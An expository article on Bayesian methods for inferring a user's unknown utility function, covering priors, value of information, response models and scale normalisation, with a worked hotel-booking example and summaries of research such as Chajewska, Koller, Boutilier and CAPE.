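# Learning an Unknown User Utility Function: Bayesian Methods for Inferring Preferences and Acting Under Uncertainty

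## Acting for a user whose utility function is unknown

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person values so that a system can make decisions or recommendations on their behalf. These values are usually represented by a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. If the system knew this function, it could calculate which option to choose. In practice, it has to choose using only a few clicks, some ratings or a sentence of instructions. Bayesian methods assign a probability to each utility function the user might have and update those probabilities based on the user's behaviour. They then use the probabilities to choose an option and to judge whether another question would be worth the user's time.

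Asking for a user's whole utility function up front is rarely practical. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, describe a medical decision that still had 66 outcomes after simplification, when interviewers in the field covered about ten outcomes an hour. Practitioners told them that people tire and become much more likely to answer inconsistently after the first few questions. Using one function for everybody avoids the interview but ignores differences between people. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, trace the blanket recommendation of prenatal testing for women over 35 to this practice, although the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about the risks.

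A good decision seldom requires knowing the user's whole utility function. As Boutilier (2002) points out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, some outcomes cannot occur in a given situation, so their utilities don't affect the choice. Others matter so little that learning their utilities would take more effort than the improvement in the decision would justify.

Boutilier's examples of useful elicitation range from product websites to clinical decisions, and the range has since widened. *IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) recommends products with uncertain outcomes, such as financial assets and insurance contracts. *GUIDE* (*Generative Utility Inference and Decision Engine*, 2026) learns traits such as risk tolerance from questions about portfolios. Personal agents face a much less well-defined version of the problem. OpenAI describes its "dots" as assistants that learn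 what matters to a user and find ways to help before the user asks, for instance by watching for apartments that fit a budget and a set of preferences (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, 2026). They also make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Whatever method such an agent uses internally, it must act with incomplete knowledge of its user.

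### Utilities, rewards and beliefs

Write u(s) for the utility of outcome s. Boutilier scales utilities so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1, which gives the numbers in between a concrete meaning. An outcome has utility 0.6 if the user would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. Most options can lead to more than one outcome. The expected utility of an option d is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

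EU(d, u) = Σₛ Pr(s | d) × u(s)

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical feedback on its behaviour, has a close relative of the utility function. A reward function R(s, a) gives a number to taking action a in state s, and in the simplest case the value of a whole course of behaviour is the sum of the rewards along the way:

R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + R(s₃, a₃) + …

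In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot infers a person's utility function by showing them pairs of trajectories (ways of carrying out a movement) and asking which they prefer. It uses the answers to estimate how much weight the person gives each feature of the motion.

When the utility function is unknown, the system starts from a prior, P(u), which is a probability for each candidate function before any evidence about this user has come in. The system then averages a second time, over the candidates:

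EU(d) = Σᵤ P(u) × EU(d, u)

If the candidates form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum. If the system must choose now, it picks the option for which this number is highest.

### The hotel example

Suppose an assistant has to book one of three hotels for a traveller. Each hotel has a price score and a location score between 0 and 1, where a higher price score means a cheaper room. The traveller's utility for a hotel is

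u = w × price score + (1 − w) × location score

The assistant knows the scores but not the weight w. Its prior assigns probability 1/3 to each of three kinds of traveller: one who cares mostly about location (w = 0.2), one who cares equally about location and price (w = 0.5), and one who cares mostly about price (w = 0.8).

| Hotel | Price score | Location score | Utility if w = 0.2 | Utility if w = 0.5 | Utility if w = 0.8 | Expected utility |
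|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The assistant books Hotel C because it has the highest expected utility. C is the best hotel for only one of the three travellers, and each of the other two would have got 0.2 more utility from a different hotel.

An assistant that knew w would book B for the first traveller, C for the second and A for the third, for an average utility of (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.733. Without knowing w, it averages 0.6. Perfect knowledge of the traveller's preferences is therefore worth 0.133, and no question or series of questions can be worth more. If every question would annoy the traveller by more than 0.133 on the same scale, the assistant should book C without asking.

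The 0.133 is also the assistant's expected decision loss, the average gap in utility between the traveller's best hotel and the one the assistant books. The gap is 0.2, 0 and 0.2 for the three travellers.

The example also shows why it can be useful to keep a whole distribution instead of a single best guess. An assistant that was certain of w = 0.5 would book C too, because expected utility here depends only on the average of w. But it would assign zero value to further knowledge, so it would have no reason to ask. The assistant needs the spread of the distribution to decide whether to find out more before booking.

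Averaging over candidate utility functions requires putting them on a common scale, as Boutilier mentions in a footnote. If every utility in the w = 0.8 column is multiplied by ten, that traveller still ranks the hotels in the same order and would make the same choices, but the expected utilities become 2.9 for A, 1.1 for B and 2.4 for C, and the assistant now books A. Behaviour alone cannot show which scale is right. The hotel example gives every candidate function the same maximum and minimum by convention, and the recommendation can depend on that convention.

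### From the value of information to uncertain utilities

The idea of assigning a value to information comes from decision analysis, a discipline named in 1963 that applies probability and utility to practical decisions. The central text on this idea is Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard criticized the use of Claude Shannon's information theory outside communications. Shannon's measure is inadequate for someone making a decision because it depends only on probabilities. If losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information.

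Howard proposed instead to ask how much a decision-maker should pay a perfect clairvoyant. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs would add only 1/96 to that profit, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can use it to control whether it wins the contract. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the two separate values combined, so the value of a fact depends on what else one knows as well as on what one can do with it.

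Howard treated the decision-maker's utility function as known and modeled uncertainty only about the world, such as costs, competitors and test results. In 2000, Chajewska, Koller and Parr treated a person's utilities as random variables too, with a prior that could come from a database of other people's utilities. This let them calculate the value of information for a question about what someone wants, as Howard had for other experiments. They tested the method on the utilities of 51 women considering prenatal testing. Chajewska and Koller also developed a way to learn the prior from partly completed interviews by sorting a population into groups with similar values. Two years later, Boutilier modeled the whole series of questions and the final decision as a single sequential decision problem, in which a question can be worth asking because it makes later questions useful.

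### The decision problem and its loop

Boutilier's formulation is general enough to cover most later work. The system has a set of options, the probability that each option leads to each outcome, and a probability distribution over the user's possible utility functions. It can ask the user questions, each with a penalty for the effort, time or irritation involved. A response model gives the probability of each answer from a user with a given utility function. Eventually the system stops asking and commits to an option. Its score is the value of that option under the user's true utility function, minus the penalties for the questions it asked.

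The questions can take many forms. Boutilier focuses on gambles like the one used above to define 0.6. *GUIDE* accepts comparisons between alternatives, user-stated rules and free text, and treats each response as evidence about the same underlying preferences.

What links an answer to the distribution is Bayes' rule. If the user gives response r to question q, the new probability of utility function u is

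P(u | r) = Pr(r | q, u) × P(u) / [ Σᵥ Pr(r | q, v) × P(v) ]

where v runs over all the candidate functions. The result is the posterior. A candidate gains probability if it made the observed answer more likely than the other candidates did on average, and loses probability otherwise.

In the hotel example, suppose the assistant asks the traveller to choose between A and B, and the traveller picks A. Assume that people pick the hotel with the higher utility nine times out of ten, and pick at random when the two are equal. The probability of picking A is then 0.1 for a traveller with w = 0.2, 0.5 for one with w = 0.5, and 0.9 for one with w = 0.8. The three values of w started out equally likely, so normalizing these probabilities gives posteriors of 0.067, 0.333 and 0.6. The expected utility of A rises to 0.66, that of B falls to 0.34 and that of C stays at 0.6, so the assistant now prefers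 A. Learning w exactly would now raise expected utility by only 0.073, a little over half of what it would have added before the question.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr built their algorithm around this cycle. It computes the best option under the current distribution and estimates the expected decision loss. If the loss is below a preset threshold, the algorithm stops and recommends that option. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates on the answer and repeats the cycle. The hotel assistant would stop after the traveller's single answer and book A if the threshold were 0.1, but would ask another question if it were 0.05.

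The posterior after one answer serves as the prior for the next, so the system does not need to go back over the whole history at every step. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) writes the posterior after n answers as proportional to the original prior multiplied by the probability of each answer in turn. This assumes that the utility function stays fixed while the system learns about it, and that each answer depends only on that function and the question, not on earlier answers. Boutilier makes the first assumption explicitly and lists utilities that change over time among the open challenges.

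### Learning from use and learning by asking

Boutilier notes that any interaction with a user can provide noisy information about utility. Bayes' rule can use this evidence even if the system didn't ask a question. For example, a traveller who clicks on A while ignoring B has revealed something about their preferences. Learning from ordinary use in this way is called passive learning. In active learning, the system selects a question in order to learn from the answer.

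Wei and Liu offer a recent passive method that infers preferences from the order in which a user clicks on products in a list, so the user never has to fill in a questionnaire. It assumes that people click first on what interests them most. If a user sees five products and clicks on two, the system infers four preferences: the first click over the second, and the second over each of the three products not clicked. It then changes its estimate of the user's utility function as little as possible while fitting the new comparisons, with some allowance for accidental clicks. However, the method keeps one running estimate and no posterior, so it doesn't directly measure the remaining uncertainty.

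Active methods ask the user questions to get evidence where it is most needed, which takes some of the user's attention. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty about the person's reward weights. This approach is most attractive for a new user, who has no history to learn from. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) addresses that case with a prior, built from population data, over which preferences tend to go together. An answer about one criterion therefore also shifts the estimates for criteria the system has not asked about.

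A system's recommendations affect what it can learn about its users, because users can react only to what they are shown. Suppose an assistant books hotel C every time. C has a utility of 0.6 for all three kinds of traveller, so under this model each kind is equally likely to be satisfied, and even a hundred satisfied stays would leave the assistant's beliefs about w unchanged. To learn anything about w, it would have to offer A or B. Wei and Liu's recommender does this by choosing each product list partly at random. Products with high estimated utility appear most often, but others sometimes appear too, which makes the immediate recommendations somewhat worse.

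## Representing the utility function and setting a prior

Before a system can assign probabilities to utility functions, its designer must choose which functions to consider. The hotel example uses only three, all of the form w × price score + (1 − w) × location score, so a single number, w, describes each traveller. This makes learning fast, but it rules out every traveller whose tastes don't fit the formula.

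### From a number per outcome to sums over attributes

The most flexible representation stores a separate utility for every outcome. It can express any preferences that expected utility allows, but the number of outcomes multiplies with each attribute added. Chajewska and Koller describe each outcome in prenatal testing by five attributes: the type of test (three possibilities), whether the fetus has Down's syndrome (two), whether and how the pregnancy ends early (three), what the woman knows about the fetus's condition (three) and whether she can have a later pregnancy (two). These give 108 outcomes, and one more yes-or-no attribute would make it 216. Unless the prior links the utilities of different outcomes, an answer about one outcome gives no information about the other 107.

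An additive model gives each attribute its own score and adds the scores up:

u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here vᵢ rates the levels of attribute i from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and λᵢ is that attribute's weight. The hotel formula is an additive model with two attributes. In the prenatal problem, an additive model needs only nine parameters: a baseline, plus one for each level of an attribute beyond its first. An additive model also allows easier questions. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005) explain in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* that a system can ask about one attribute's levels without mentioning the other attributes. The system needs questions about complete outcomes only to set the weights.

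These savings depend on the strong assumption that the user is indifferent between any two gambles that offer the same chances on each attribute taken separately. Suppose one coin toss decides between a hotel that scores 1 on both price and location and a hotel that scores 0 on both. Another coin toss decides between hotel A, which is cheap but remote, and hotel B, which is central but expensive. Each toss gives a 50% chance of a good price and a 50% chance of a good location, so the hotel formula values both tosses at 0.5 whatever w is. A traveller who can put up with one flaw but not two would much prefer the toss between A and B, and no value of w can represent that preference. Chajewska and Koller report that researchers who looked for additive structure in databases of medical utilities rarely found it.

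Generalized additive models allow some interactions by scoring small groups of attributes together. The groups may overlap, as in u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃). Chajewska and colleagues describe a prenatal model of this kind that needs 27 parameters instead of 108. The number of parameters grows at most linearly with the number of groups but exponentially with the size of each group, so the model stays small only if most interactions involve few attributes.

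It is hard to ask users about the parts of such a model because the parts have no meaning of their own. Braziunas and Boutilier show that, in the formula above, adding any function of x₂ to u₁ and subtracting it from u₂ leaves every total unchanged. In their example, u₁ is 10 for one pair of levels and 5 for another, and after this kind of shift the values are 5 and 10. They solve this by asking about one group of attributes while holding the attributes that interact with it at fixed default levels. The user can then ignore all the remaining attributes, which matters in problems like the 26-variable product configuration task they tested.

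Someone also has to choose how to group the attributes. Chajewska and Koller automated this search using the utilities of 51 women, and the best-scoring models divided the women into three clusters with different groupings of attributes. They do not claim that this is the true structure, and their tests on artificial data suggest treating it with caution. When the data came from two clusters and the algorithm had data on 10 to 100 people, it always found one fully additive cluster and one in which all the attributes interacted, whatever the true structure was. It needed data on 1,000 to 5,000 people to recover the correct structure or come close.

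### Gaussian processes and latent user vectors

A Gaussian process treats the utilities of any set of options as jointly Gaussian, without assuming a fixed formula for the utility function. The correlation between two options' utilities depends on how similar the options are. A common choice is exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the options' attribute scores and ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. The designer then has to set only ℓ, an average utility and a spread, or estimate them from data.

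With ℓ = 0.5, the correlation between hotels A and C is 0.35, and the correlation between A and B is 0.02. Learning that the traveller likes A more than expected would raise the estimate for C somewhat and leave the estimate for B almost unchanged. In the linear model, by contrast, A's utility is w and B's is 1 − w, so learning one determines the other exactly. A Gaussian process can represent curves and interactions that nobody specified in advance, including the preferences of the traveller who can't put up with two flaws, but it needs evidence about options similar to those being estimated. Far from such evidence, its estimate returns to the prior average, and when options have dozens of attributes, nearly every option is far from the few the user has commented on.

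A latent user vector describes the person instead of the options. It is a short list of unobserved numbers, z, from which the model predicts all of the user's preferences. In a linear version, the user's preference on criterion c is β_c · z plus noise, where the weights β_c are the same for everyone. With ten numbers per user and 1,000 products, the model has 10,000 shared weights to estimate from earlier users but only ten unknowns for each new one. In a simpler version, z is a label for the type of user, like the three kinds of traveller in the hotel example. Both versions fail for a person whose tastes combine in a way not found among earlier users.

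### Where the prior comes from

Some priors are assumptions chosen partly for convenience. Boutilier considers mixtures of uniform distributions because they are easy to update. If a user says whether an outcome is worth more or less than 0.5, each uniform distribution splits into two uniform pieces with different weights.

A prior that looks neutral can still imply strong beliefs. Suppose an option leads to one of 100 equally likely outcomes, and the prior gives each outcome an independent, uniformly distributed utility between 0 and 1. Before the user has said anything, there is about a 95% probability that the option's expected utility lies between 0.44 and 0.56, because the high and low utilities average out.

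Expert judgement helps less with utilities than with probabilities. A doctor can estimate the risk of a miscarriage, but Chajewska and Koller point out that there is no comparable expert on what a particular patient values. Experts can still supply general constraints, for example that most travellers prefer the cheaper of two otherwise identical hotels. Language models can now supply similar guesses.

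Data from earlier users can replace much of the guesswork in setting a prior. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998) sorts the utility functions of earlier patients into clusters, then tries to identify which cluster a new patient belongs to. Chajewska and Koller's later model keeps more of the variation by giving each subpopulation its own average utility function and pattern of correlations. A new user can be anywhere in the resulting distribution.

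Correlations let the system learn about things it hasn't asked. Suppose earlier guests rated the importance of a quiet room and of a desk from 1 to 5. Both ratings averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them was 0.6. If a new guest gives quiet a 5, the expected rating for the desk is

3 + 0.6 × (5 − 3) = 4.2

and its standard deviation falls from 1 to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. If the correlation were 0, the system would still expect a 3 for the desk. Estimating correlations takes a lot of data, however. Chajewska and colleagues expected a woman's utilities for different outcomes involving Down's syndrome to be related, but in their experiments they used a prior without correlations because 51 women were too few to estimate them reliably.

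### CAPE: predicting preferences that nobody asked about

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, by Avinandan Bose, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues, tests how much correlations between preferences can help a language-model assistant with a new user. Their method, CAPE (cold-start adaptive preference elicitation), learns these correlations from earlier users' complete preference profiles and uses them to predict a new user's profile from a few answers.

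The preferences are about how an assistant explains its answer, such as whether it uses humour, formal definitions or real-world examples. The tests cover medical, mathematical, commonsense and social reasoning, with 100 problems in each area and 50 simulated users per problem. For each problem, CAPE asks about five of the 15 most relevant criteria. A user typically cares about only two to four of the 15, so five random questions would cover about one criterion that matters to the user.

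CAPE makes its predictions with Bayesian linear regression. For each criterion, the regression uses 28 inputs, two for each of the other 14 criteria: whether the user has answered a question about it, and what the answer was. Adding an intercept gives 29 parameters per criterion, or about 12,000 for the roughly 400 criteria in the study. A language model, GPT-4.1, then writes a response based on the predicted profile and judges how well the response suits the user. On the scale below, a response written with no information about the user scores 0, and one written with the user's full profile scores 100.

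| Area | Population average, no questions | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Commonsense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |

CAPE reached 77–87% of the full-profile score, compared with 55–76% for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning system was an 8-billion-parameter language model that learned to ask questions by trial and error, receiving one score at the end of each conversation. After training, it asked every user the same questions in mathematics. CAPE had an easier learning problem because its training data gave the correct value for each criterion, so it did not have to infer which of five questions had been useful.

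The population average is a more informative baseline. Giving every user a response based on average preferences, without questions, reached 72–82%, and CAPE's five questions added 4 to 6 points. The reinforcement-learning system did worse than this baseline in three of the four areas, so CAPE's large lead over that system is little evidence of the value of asking questions.

Bose and colleagues also tested which parts of CAPE matter, and found that the benefit came much more from modeling correlations between criteria than from how questions were chosen. Without correlations, scores stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked. With correlations, choosing each question based on earlier answers closed 24% of the remaining gap to the full profile after five questions, compared with 21% for choosing at random. Random selection caught up after six questions.

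These results come from simulated users, each played by a language model instructed to answer briefly and consistently with a fixed profile. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users add noise, contradict themselves and change their minds. The experiment also can't show whether real people's preferences about explanations are as predictable from one another as those in the simulated profiles.

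### Users whom the prior fits badly

The correlations that help a typical user can mislead the system about an unusual one. A guest who wants a quiet room to sleep in may have no use for a desk, but the hotel's model will still predict that the guest wants one.

A strong prior can outweigh what a person says directly. Suppose a population's utilities for some outcome have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and answers about it have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. A new user whose true utility is 0.9 reports 0.9. With Gaussian distributions, Bayes' rule gives this answer a weight of 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2, so the new estimate is 0.42. Even if the user gives the same answer four times, with independent errors, the estimate only rises to 0.6. Chajewska and Koller recommend this smoothing because it removes noise, which it does for most people. They also suggest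 asking extra questions when someone's utility function looks atypical, in case fatigue or a misunderstanding caused the answers. These questions protect a person with unusual values only if the system eventually accepts their answers.

A prior with separate groups does better. Suppose 5% of the population belongs to a minority whose average utility for the outcome is 0.9, with the same spread as the majority. After one answer of 0.9, the probability that the user belongs to the minority rises from 5% to 66%, and the estimate is 0.74 instead of 0.42. But the model can only include the minority if the data contain enough of its members, and a database of 51 people would have only two or three.

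How researchers collect and clean the data can shrink such groups further. The prenatal database began with 70 women at a San Francisco clinic, but the prior used only the answers of the 51 who completed the whole interview. Bose and colleagues excluded criteria that fewer than three users cared about, to keep the statistics reliable. A preference shared by only two of a problem's 50 users could therefore disappear from both the model and the evaluation, and CAPE's scores would not reflect the effect on those users.

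A low average loss can also hide large individual losses. With the looser of two stopping rules, Chajewska and colleagues' method lost an average of 0.01 to 0.04 in utility, depending on the mother's age, but the largest loss for any woman was 0.28. They don't report whether that woman's values were unusual.

Letting the prior depend on what the system knows about the person can improve the fit. Chajewska and Koller mention evidence that people who have experienced an outcome tend to give it a higher utility than people who only imagine it. A prior based on healthy people could therefore underestimate how much patients value life with an illness. Chajewska and Koller also recommend asking a few questions whose answers the model already predicts with confidence. If those predictions are wrong, the model's structure probably doesn't suit this user.

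### Putting utility functions on a common scale

As the hotel example showed, multiplying one candidate utility function by ten can change which hotel the assistant books, even though the rescaled function represents the same preferences. If u represents someone's preferences among gambles, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) proves that no other functions do. Economists call this uniqueness up to a positive affine transformation.

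A multiplier much smaller than ten can be enough. Suppose the assistant must choose between hotels A and B and considers only two hypotheses. It assigns probability 0.6 to the traveller caring mostly about location and 0.4 to the traveller caring mostly about price.

| | Location hypothesis (0.6) | Price hypothesis (0.4) | Expected utility | Expected utility with the price hypothesis doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
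| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The assistant books hotel B on the original scale, but it books hotel A if the utilities under the price hypothesis are doubled, or multiplied by anything above 1.5. Adding a constant to the utilities under one hypothesis would not affect the choice, because it would change the expected utility of both hotels by the same amount.

Boutilier (2003) examines this problem in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*. Expected expected utility is utility averaged over both outcomes and utility functions. He observes that decisions based on this average depend on how one represents each utility function, and uses the basic axioms of decision theory to work out when such decisions are sensible.

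Under a common response model, a user's choices alone can't determine the scale of their utility function. In this model, the log odds that a user picks A over B are β × [u(A) − u(B)], where β measures how consistently the user chooses the better option. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that multiplying all the utilities by some number has the same effect on choices as multiplying β by that number. For example, a user who almost always picks the cheaper hotel may care a great deal about price, or may care moderately and choose carefully.

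The usual remedy is Boutilier's scale, which assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. There is good reason to use it when all the candidate utility functions have the same best and worst outcomes. In the original hotel example, all three kinds of traveller would rank a hotel with two scores of 1 highest and one with two scores of 0 lowest. Each would be indifferent between hotel C and a gamble with a 60% chance of the top hotel and a 40% chance of the bottom one. For hotel A, the equivalent chance of the top hotel is 20%, 50% or 80%, depending on the traveller, which averages 50%. Every kind of traveller prefers a higher chance of the top hotel, so it makes sense to compare 60% with 50%. The comparison still assumes that the difference between the top and bottom hotels matters equally to all three. If the candidates have different best or worst outcomes, for instance because the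 user might love or hate nightlife, the percentages no longer refer to the same gamble.

Other ways of normalizing can lead to different decisions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) normalizes the weights in a linear utility function in two ways, making either the weights or their squares sum to 1. For a single user with known weights, both give the same ranking of options. But suppose a traveller has a 40% chance of caring only about price and a 60% chance of caring equally about price and location. The choice is between hotel A and a new hotel, D, which has a price score of 0.5 and a location score of 1. If the weights sum to 1, A has an expected utility of 0.70 and D has 0.65, so the assistant would book A. If their squares sum to 1, A has 0.82 and D has 0.84, so it would book D.

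Boutilier's 2002 paper suggests money as a substitute scale. The assistant would express each hypothesis as how much more the traveller would pay for one hotel than another, which it can at least ask about. This works best when an extra dollar is worth about the same to the traveller under every hypothesis. It is much less convincing for comparing different people's preferences, because a rich traveller may pay more than a poor one for a better hotel even if the improvement matters less to the rich traveller.

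When no scale is clearly right, the designer can calculate how much the relative scale of two hypotheses would have to change to reverse the recommendation. In the choice between A and B, a multiplier of only 1.5 would reverse it, so the assistant has little basis for preferring B. If reversing it took a multiplier of 20, the choice of scale would matter much less.

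## Modelling how choices, clicks and words reveal utility

What a system can learn about a user's utility function from a click or an answer depends on the response model, the term Pr(r | q, u) in Bayes' rule. For example, if everyone clicks the first hotel on the page regardless of taste, a click on that hotel leaves the probabilities of the possible utility functions unchanged.

### The main response models

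The simplest assumption is that users never make mistakes. Each choice then rules out every utility function under which another option was better. A single mistake can permanently eliminate the user's true utility function, because Bayes' rule multiplies its probability by zero.

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) compares this model with others that allow mistakes. In the constant-error model, the user picks each option other than the best with the same small probability ε, so with k options the probability of picking the best one is 1 − (k − 1)ε. The first update in the hotel example used this model with ε = 0.1. Under this model, no choice completely rules out a candidate utility function, but the user is as likely to pick a terrible hotel by mistake as one that is almost as good as the best.

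The logit model makes small mistakes more common than large ones. The probability that the user picks x from a set S is

Pr(x | S, u) = exp(β × u(x)) / Σ_y exp(β × u(y))

where y runs over the options in S. For two options, this reduces to

Pr(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [u(x) − u(y)]))

Statisticians call the two-option version the Bradley–Terry model, and the general version is associated with the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and as β grows the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. When two options differ in utility by 1/β, the user picks the worse one about 27% of the time. When they differ by 5/β, the user picks the worse one less than 1% of the time.

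Luce's model also implies that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available, which Viappiani and Boutilier describe as one of the more controversial axioms of choice theory. If a traveller is indifferent between hotels A and B, and a second hotel identical to B is added, the logit model predicts that the traveller will choose each hotel a third of the time. But a traveller who first decides between cheap and central would still pick A half the time. If travellers choose this way, an assistant using the logit model with β = 5 will treat a choice of A from the longer list as stronger evidence than it is, and its mean for w will rise to 0.710 instead of 0.681.

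The probit model goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that the user perceives each utility with a normally distributed error and picks whichever option seems better at that moment:

Pr(x over y) = Φ([u(x) − u(y)] / s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. With s = 0.32, the probit curve closely follows the logit curve with β = 5 for small utility differences, but the curves diverge for large ones. For a utility difference of 1, the logit model gives a 0.7% chance of a mistake and the probit model less than 0.1%, so a single bizarre answer has more influence under probit.

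The choice of model can change which answers count as strong evidence. This table gives the mean of w after one answer, starting from the usual prior mean of 0.5.

| Response model | Traveller picks A over B | Traveller picks A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| Constant error, ε = 0.1 | 0.660 | 0.718 |
| Logit, β = 5 | 0.681 | 0.650 |
| Probit, s = 0.32 | 0.688 | 0.655 |

Under the first two models, picking A over C is the stronger evidence of caring about price, because only the traveller with w = 0.8 prefers A to C. Under logit and probit it is the weaker evidence, because the traveller with w = 0.5 likes C only slightly more than A and would often pick A anyway.

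*Time will tell* (2018) points out that logit and probit also both assume that the errors follow the same distribution in every pair of options. But a traveller may find it easy to compare two hotels that differ only in price and hard to compare a hotel with a campsite, even if the difference in utility is the same.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually relies on the logit formula too, under the name Boltzmann or noisily rational choice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends it to behaviour that doesn't look like a choice. When a person switches a robot off, for example, they have in effect chosen to have it stop where it is rather than carry on with its plan. The robot can then update as if the person had compared the two options and preferred the first.

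### How β changes the recommendation

In the hotel example, the difference in utility between A and B is 2w − 1, which is −0.6, 0 and 0.6 for the three kinds of traveller. The traveller picks A over B, and the assistant updates with the logit model.

| | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | Mean of w | Hotel booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.5 | C |
| Likelihood, β = 5 | 0.047 | 0.5 | 0.953 | | |
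| Posterior, β = 5 | 0.032 | 0.333 | 0.635 | 0.681 | A |
| Likelihood, β = 1 | 0.354 | 0.5 | 0.646 | | |
| Posterior, β = 1 | 0.236 | 0.333 | 0.430 | 0.558 | C |

The expected utility of A is the mean of w, and C has a utility of 0.6 for everyone. Given the same answer from the traveller, the assistant switches to A if β = 5 but stays with C if β = 1. The booking therefore depends on the assumed consistency, β, and changes when β is about 1.83.

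Many systems set β without measuring it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. How careless a person this implies depends on the scale of the utilities. If hotel utilities run from 0 to 1, β = 1 describes a rather careless traveller, but if they run from 0 to 100, it describes one who almost never makes a mistake.

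Ghosal and colleagues tested the default β on simulated people in small grid worlds, where the learner had 1,000 candidate reward functions and five pieces of feedback. For comparison, they first estimated β from 20 calibration responses to reward functions that the learner already knew. The estimated β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the default when the simulated people were very noisy.

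Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a traveller with w = 0.2 picks A by mistake, the likelihood of the true w is 0.354 at β = 1, 0.047 at β = 5 and 0.0025 at β = 10. An assistant that assumes a high β will need many correct answers to recover from that mistake, while assuming a low β slows learning but keeps one mistake from nearly ruling out the true w. They therefore recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate is available.

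That advice is less reliable when the system also decides what kind of feedback to request. In one of their simulations, people were very consistent in comparisons (β = 10) and almost random in demonstrations (β = 0.1). A default of 1 for both undervalued the comparisons, and using the correct values to choose the questions made a significant difference. Even when β was the same for every kind of feedback, the best kind depended on the value of β. Demonstrations were more informative when people were consistent, and comparisons were more informative when they were inconsistent. An inconsistent demonstrator can do almost anything, including things that reveal little, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, both of them informative.

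A study with real people suggested the same thing, but it had only seven participants, and the researchers had deliberately made the controls for demonstrations difficult. Calibration also requires people to act on preferences the researchers assign them. A traveller choosing for an imaginary guest may be more or less careful than one spending their own money.

The assistant can instead treat β as unknown and average over it too. If it gives β = 1 and β = 5 equal probability, the mean of w after the traveller picks A is 0.620, and the assistant narrowly prefers A. The assistant can't learn from one answer how consistent the traveller is, because the prior is symmetrical and the traveller had an overall probability of 0.5 of choosing A under both values of β, which therefore remain equally likely.

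### What choices leave undetermined

More answers help, but comparisons can determine only the product β × [u(x) − u(y)]. Adding a constant to every utility leaves that product unchanged.

The hotel formula removes part of this ambiguity by fixing the utility of the best possible hotel at 1 and the worst at 0, but choices between one pair of hotels still cannot determine both w and β. If a traveller picks A over B 73% of the time, β × (2w − 1) is about 1, which fits w = 0.6 with β = 5, w = 0.75 with β = 2, and w = 1 with β = 1. Asking about A and C can separate these cases, because travellers with these three combinations would pick A 50%, 57% and 60% of the time, respectively. But telling 50% from 57% with reasonable confidence takes nearly 200 answers, far more than any traveller will give.

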